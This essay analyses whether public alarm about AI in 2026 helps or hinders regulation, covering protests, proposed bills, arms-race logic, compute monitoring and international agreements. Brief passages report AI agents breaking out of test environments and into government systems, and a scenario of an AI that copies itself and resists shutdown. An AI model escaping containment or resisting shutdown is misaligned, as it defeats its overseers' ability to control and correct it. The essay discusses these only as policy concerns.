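Events in London support the first premise. PauseAI UK, which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, had two people at its first protest in 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands signed up within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. PauseAI's march to Downing Street on 21 November drew about 1,000 people according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, and "hundreds" according to Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026). If "tens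 of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 5% of the new supporters marched, but PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far.

In San Francisco, where several of the companies have their headquarters, only about two dozen people came to a rally on 17 September, nine days after Coxon's post (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The same warning evidently produced very different turnouts, and an existing organisation that people could join may partly explain the difference.

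Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates also rushed to release proposals in September. Maryland Governor Wes Moore announced a plan to regulate AI, and California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom's order put an existing law into effect sooner, so the pressure seems to have sped up policy more than it changed its direction.

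In 2025 Congress considered a measure the industry wanted, which would have barred the states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) credits the defeat to an "unlikely coalition" of people who feared catastrophe, people more concerned with jobs and bias, and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon. Tran argues that anxiety about AI leads to paralysis unless somebody channels it into coordinated action. The vote is consistent with the claim about coordination, but it isn't evidence about paralysis, and it can't show whether the measure would have survived if nobody had feared extinction.

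The argument's main weakness is that alarm can fade before a law passes. Laws usually take months or years to pass, but the attention that followed *The Day After* faded within weeks. Alarm can help pass a law only if it lasts long enough, or if campaigners use it to build an organisation that does.

### Withdrawal by citizens and officials

The opposite argument has four steps:

1. Many people think the danger is grave.
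2. They doubt that anything would reduce it.
3. People in this position manage their fear instead of the danger.
4. More alarm therefore means fewer people working on the problem.

American polls suggest that the first two steps hold for a large part of the public. The third step comes from Witte's model, and reviews of fear messages differ on what happens when people doubt the remedy.

*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay by a career adviser in AI safety, extends the argument to governments. Its author expects policymakers to defer decisions or make speeches instead of rules if they see AI as a severe threat but have no confidence in their tools. The essay also draws on research suggesting that fear narrows attention, and that people stay committed to a task only if they feel competent, free to choose and connected to others. Constant talk of extinction could weaken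 all three feelings. The author concludes that institutions must both control the technology and preserve people's sense that they can act.

Witte's model could plausibly extend to governments, but nobody has tested this. The experiments behind it concern individuals, while a minister who feels helpless still has civil servants, a timetable and an opposition asking questions. Legislatures also delay because of lobbying or honest disagreement, so delay is not evidence of fear. Researchers could ask legislators how dangerous they think AI is and how much they trust the available remedies, then track which of them sponsor bills over the next two years.

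Fear of environmental crisis can spur both activism and denial, and *Fear, Pathology, and Feelings of Agency* (2025) acknowledges that nobody understands very well why. If fear has both effects, the fourth step doesn't follow even when most people withdraw. Suppose a warning turns one adult in 1,000 into a campaigner and makes one in five stop following the subject. In a country of 50 million adults, that means 50,000 new campaigners and 10 million people who no longer follow the subject. The campaign gains if those 10 million would never have acted anyway, but loses if it later needs their votes.

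### Bad rules and strong leaders

Fear might also move a government to act, but badly. On this view, frightened voters want quick, visible action, and politicians rush to pass sweeping rules or give power to whoever promises protection. The rules then miss the real danger or cause harm themselves, and remain in force after the fear has passed.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, President George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls rose from 51% to 90% within two weeks. Within seven weeks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, and parts of it lasted well over a decade. But Americans had just seen thousands of people die, whereas the AI warnings concern something that hasn't happened. Laboratory studies give little reason to expect that feeling a loss of control alone makes people turn to strong leaders, since the best-known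 finding of this kind failed to replicate.

Critics of Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence say it is badly aimed. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. News reports describe a narrower ban, on AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. Today's models already match skilled people at many tasks, so a court might find that the ban covers products already on sale. The magazine Reason made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

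The bill would also have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but the destruction may be impossible to verify. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a model already involves storing many copies of it on different chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

These faults are real, but fear probably didn't cause them. The sponsors announced the bill before the September alarm, and they had little reason to narrow a bill that was unlikely to pass. Public argument can also improve a proposal. By November, according to Reason, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Similarly, in California, Newsom vetoed a sweeping AI safety bill in 2024, a group of experts drafted alternatives, and the state then passed a milder law that Anthropic and some critics of the first bill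 supported.

### Fear of a rival's AI

Some people fear that another country will build powerful AI first. If two governments each believe that the other's lead would be disastrous, neither will slow down alone, and both may take risks they would avoid without a competitor. Vinge made much the same argument in 1993.

The table shows the reasoning when two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for "us".

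| | They slow down | They race |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 1 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other slows down, a country gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if the other races, it gets 1 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if they slowed down together.

Now suppose both governments also come to fear AI itself. They think a country that races ahead alone may lose control of what it builds, so racing ahead alone is worth only 2. Each country now does better by slowing down if the other slows down (3 beats 2), but still does better by racing if the other races. A treaty can therefore work if each can check that the other is keeping it.

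A single warning can increase both the fear of AI, which encourages a society to slow development, and the fear of a rival, which encourages it to speed up. A general who hears that AI could overpower humanity may also conclude that it could overpower an enemy.

Historical evidence suggests that fear of a rival can drive a race even when the rival is behind. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. By late 1961, American intelligence had learned that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The two countries later accepted inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and Barnett cites these inspections as a precedent for AI.

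Cappelletti reports that one of the central arguments against sweeping American restrictions on AI in 2026 was that China would carry on developing it alone. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. It is hard to say how much fear of China adds to the pressure to hurry, because AI companies also compete with one another for customers and would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

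### What effective regulation has needed

*Fear and Collective Efficacy* also examines why American governments regulated some technologies well and others badly. It compares railways, electricity and nuclear power with financial derivatives and internet platforms. Legislators understood none of them in technical detail. The author finds three conditions in the successful cases: harms that people could see, central points where the government could apply pressure, and lasting expert bodies that legislators could delegate to.

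Five cases chosen with their outcomes already known can suggest such conditions but can't confirm them, and derivatives fit the pattern less well than the essay implies. In 1998 Brooksley Born, the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, raised the possibility of regulating derivatives that banks traded privately. The commission had expertise, and a few large banks handled most of the trade. Some of the harm was also visible, because a large hedge fund that relied heavily on derivatives nearly collapsed that year. All three conditions were therefore at least partly present. But the Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from the commission's oversight. The will to overrule the industry and its allies in government was missing, and public fear might supply it.

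For AI, the first condition holds only in part. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. These harms are visible but small compared with losing control of AI altogether, which might become visible only once it was too late to regulate.

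The same committee found gaps in the third condition. The weaknesses it listed in British regulation included the lack of legal powers to access companies' models and to stop dangerous activity. Without these powers, experts depend on the companies' goodwill.

The second condition holds for now, and Barnett's paper is largely about how governments could lose it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and a few factories make nearly all of them. A government that wanted to restrain AI could therefore monitor a limited number of large data centres. But better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given level of ability requires. Estimates of the reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, the same training would need far fewer in two years:

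*100,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 11,000 chips, or 100,000 ÷ 60² ≈ 28 chips*

Inspectors could find 11,000 chips in one place, but 28 would fit in a small room.

Barnett also describes how restraining AI could become politically harder. People and businesses may come to depend on AI, investors may bet heavily on further progress, and AI companies may gain more influence over politics. He regards company influence as reversible, social dependence as difficult to reverse, and more efficient training methods and the existence of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Public fear that arrives late could therefore change the politics after the means of restraining AI are gone.

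Nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so Barnett advises governments to act early on measures he considers cheap, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. This advice is hard to test, because someone who doesn't know where those points lie can claim at any time that one is near. Some of the measures also have drawbacks that Barnett doesn't discuss. He wants governments to restrict how many chips small buyers can purchase and steer them towards renting from a few large data centres, which are easier to watch. Tran warns that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control about two-thirds of cloud computing, and wants regulators to break up such concentration. A government that follows Barnett's advice makes AI easier to restrict, but it also strengthens companies that may lobby against restrictions.

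### Autumn 2026: sequence and cause

A good deal of political activity followed the September warnings, but the warnings may not have caused all of it. It helps to know whether each event was already under way before Coxon's post of 8 September and what reasons the people responsible gave.

The Sanders–Casar bill was under way before the alarm, which had probably brought it attention by the time its sponsors released the details on 23 September. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

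On 14 September the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government for immediate action on AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came out of an inquiry into matters such as sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners. It wasn't a response to the warnings, since a committee doesn't gather evidence and write a report of this kind in six days.

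The alarm is more likely to have changed President Trump's tone. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

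Trump changed his language a good deal but barely changed his position on regulation. The warnings may have made it harder for him to keep calling the danger a hoax. But midterm elections, talks with China's leader and reports of AI agents breaking into real systems came in the same months, and any of them could have had the same effect. Internal memos would be the best evidence of whether the warnings mattered, as they were for the nuclear freeze campaign's effect on Reagan.

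*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the British government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but could not agree on how far the rules should go. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will promote the compact when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

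The compact addresses loss of control directly, so the alarm plausibly influenced it, but the incidents with AI agents plausibly did too. It is still a proposal. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so slow negotiations could delay the law. Agreeing on principles is much easier than agreeing to data centre inspections, which Barnett thinks lasting restraint would require.

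### Whether worried researchers should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). A researcher who follows this advice takes her skill away from the company and can speak more freely, and outsiders learn from her departure that something is wrong.

The objection to resigning is that it weakens safety work at the companies with the most powerful models. Suppose five members of a ten-person safety team would oppose a reckless release. If those five resign, nobody left on the team will object, and the five will lose access to the company's internal evidence. The company may also replace them with people who are less worried.

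The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. The project went on without him. He then campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared a Nobel Peace Prize, but he couldn't influence the decisions made about the bomb in 1945.

The events of September suggest that people who leave and people who stay can reinforce each other. Coxon's resignation drew attention, but Evan Hubinger's support was persuasive in large part because he still led alignment research at Anthropic. A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind later endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill without resigning. Whether Bengio is right depends on how many would leave together and on whether companies listen to those who remain. One resignation does little to slow a company, but losing half its senior researchers could slow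 it a great deal.

### Protest and violence

Protests against AI in 2026 were mostly peaceful. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that in October protesters across the United States called for a freeze on AI development and for action by Congress. On 5 December, hundreds of people marched through London in the "March Against the Machines". *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) says police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. Some placards mentioned AI "stopping" humanity, but the organisers' Pull The Plug website focuses on surveillance, misinformation, copyright and the environmental damage from data centres. The size of such a march is therefore a poor measure of how many people fear extinction.

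A few protesters broke the law without hurting anyone. In August the police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that a court jailed a woman for locking the doors of OpenAI's building during a protest.

There has also been one serious attack. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. He has pleaded not guilty to charges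 that include attempted murder. In July his lawyer said the man had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

If both accounts are accurate, warnings about AI may have given a very ill man a target without being the main cause of his violence. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its online forum over about two years, and that none explicitly called for violence. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack.

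Police in San Francisco have responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026). These threats and the attack came before the September alarm, so it did not cause them. It is unclear whether threats have become more common since. Tens of thousands of people have joined campaigns against AI, and very few of them have threatened anyone.

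Violence would probably also harm the cause. The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent civil rights protests in 1960s America moved white voters in nearby counties towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans.

### Giving people a remedy they can believe in

If people withdraw because they doubt that anything will work, campaigners and governments could try to give them good reasons to think something will. *Fear and Collective Efficacy* recommends pursuing visible, achievable successes that are large enough to matter, such as mandatory safety reports. There is little direct evidence that this works for AI, but small local victories helped the nuclear freeze campaign grow.

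A specific demand makes success easier to recognise. A person can tell whether a legislature has given inspectors access to AI models, but not whether it has "made AI safe". Meeting the demand also has to reduce the danger. Residents can block a data centre at a single planning meeting, but the company may then build it abroad, where inspectors could find it harder to monitor.

Visible successes can also mislead. A rule requiring a company to publish a reassuring document might calm the public without making anything safer. Independent checks of whether a rule has changed what companies do would help people judge how confident to be.

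Another option is a citizens' assembly, in which a government or campaign group picks ordinary people by lottery to hear experts, discuss a question for several days and make recommendations. Ireland held one on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Its 99 members recommended much more liberal rules than most politicians had thought possible, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

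Members of an assembly can therefore learn that taking part works, or that it doesn't, depending on what the government does with the results. Britain has now had what Pull The Plug calls its first major citizens' assembly on AI, and the campaign invited marchers to discuss the results after the December march. If the government doesn't commit to replying publicly to each recommendation, the assembly could leave people feeling more powerless than before.

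### Reforming institutions instead of predicting superintelligence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the case for keeping things as they are. They call for institutional reform, and consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

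This programme would suit a public that feels powerless, because many more people can contribute to it. Only a few governments and companies can restrain the most advanced AI, but every hospital can prepare for a cyberattack and every court can decide how to handle forged evidence. These preparations would be useful even if the worst forecasts turned out to be wrong.

Barnett's paper raises the most serious objection, which is that a society can recover from fraud or a power cut, but perhaps not from the release of an AI system that copies itself and resists being shut down. Resilience might slow such a system or limit the damage, but it couldn't replace prevention. How much effort should go into each depends on whether AI can become that dangerous before institutions can adapt, and Barnett and Kapoor's group disagree about that.

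The schoolteacher can act without settling that disagreement. Her school board could adopt a plan for running the school for a week without its computers, and she could attend the vote.
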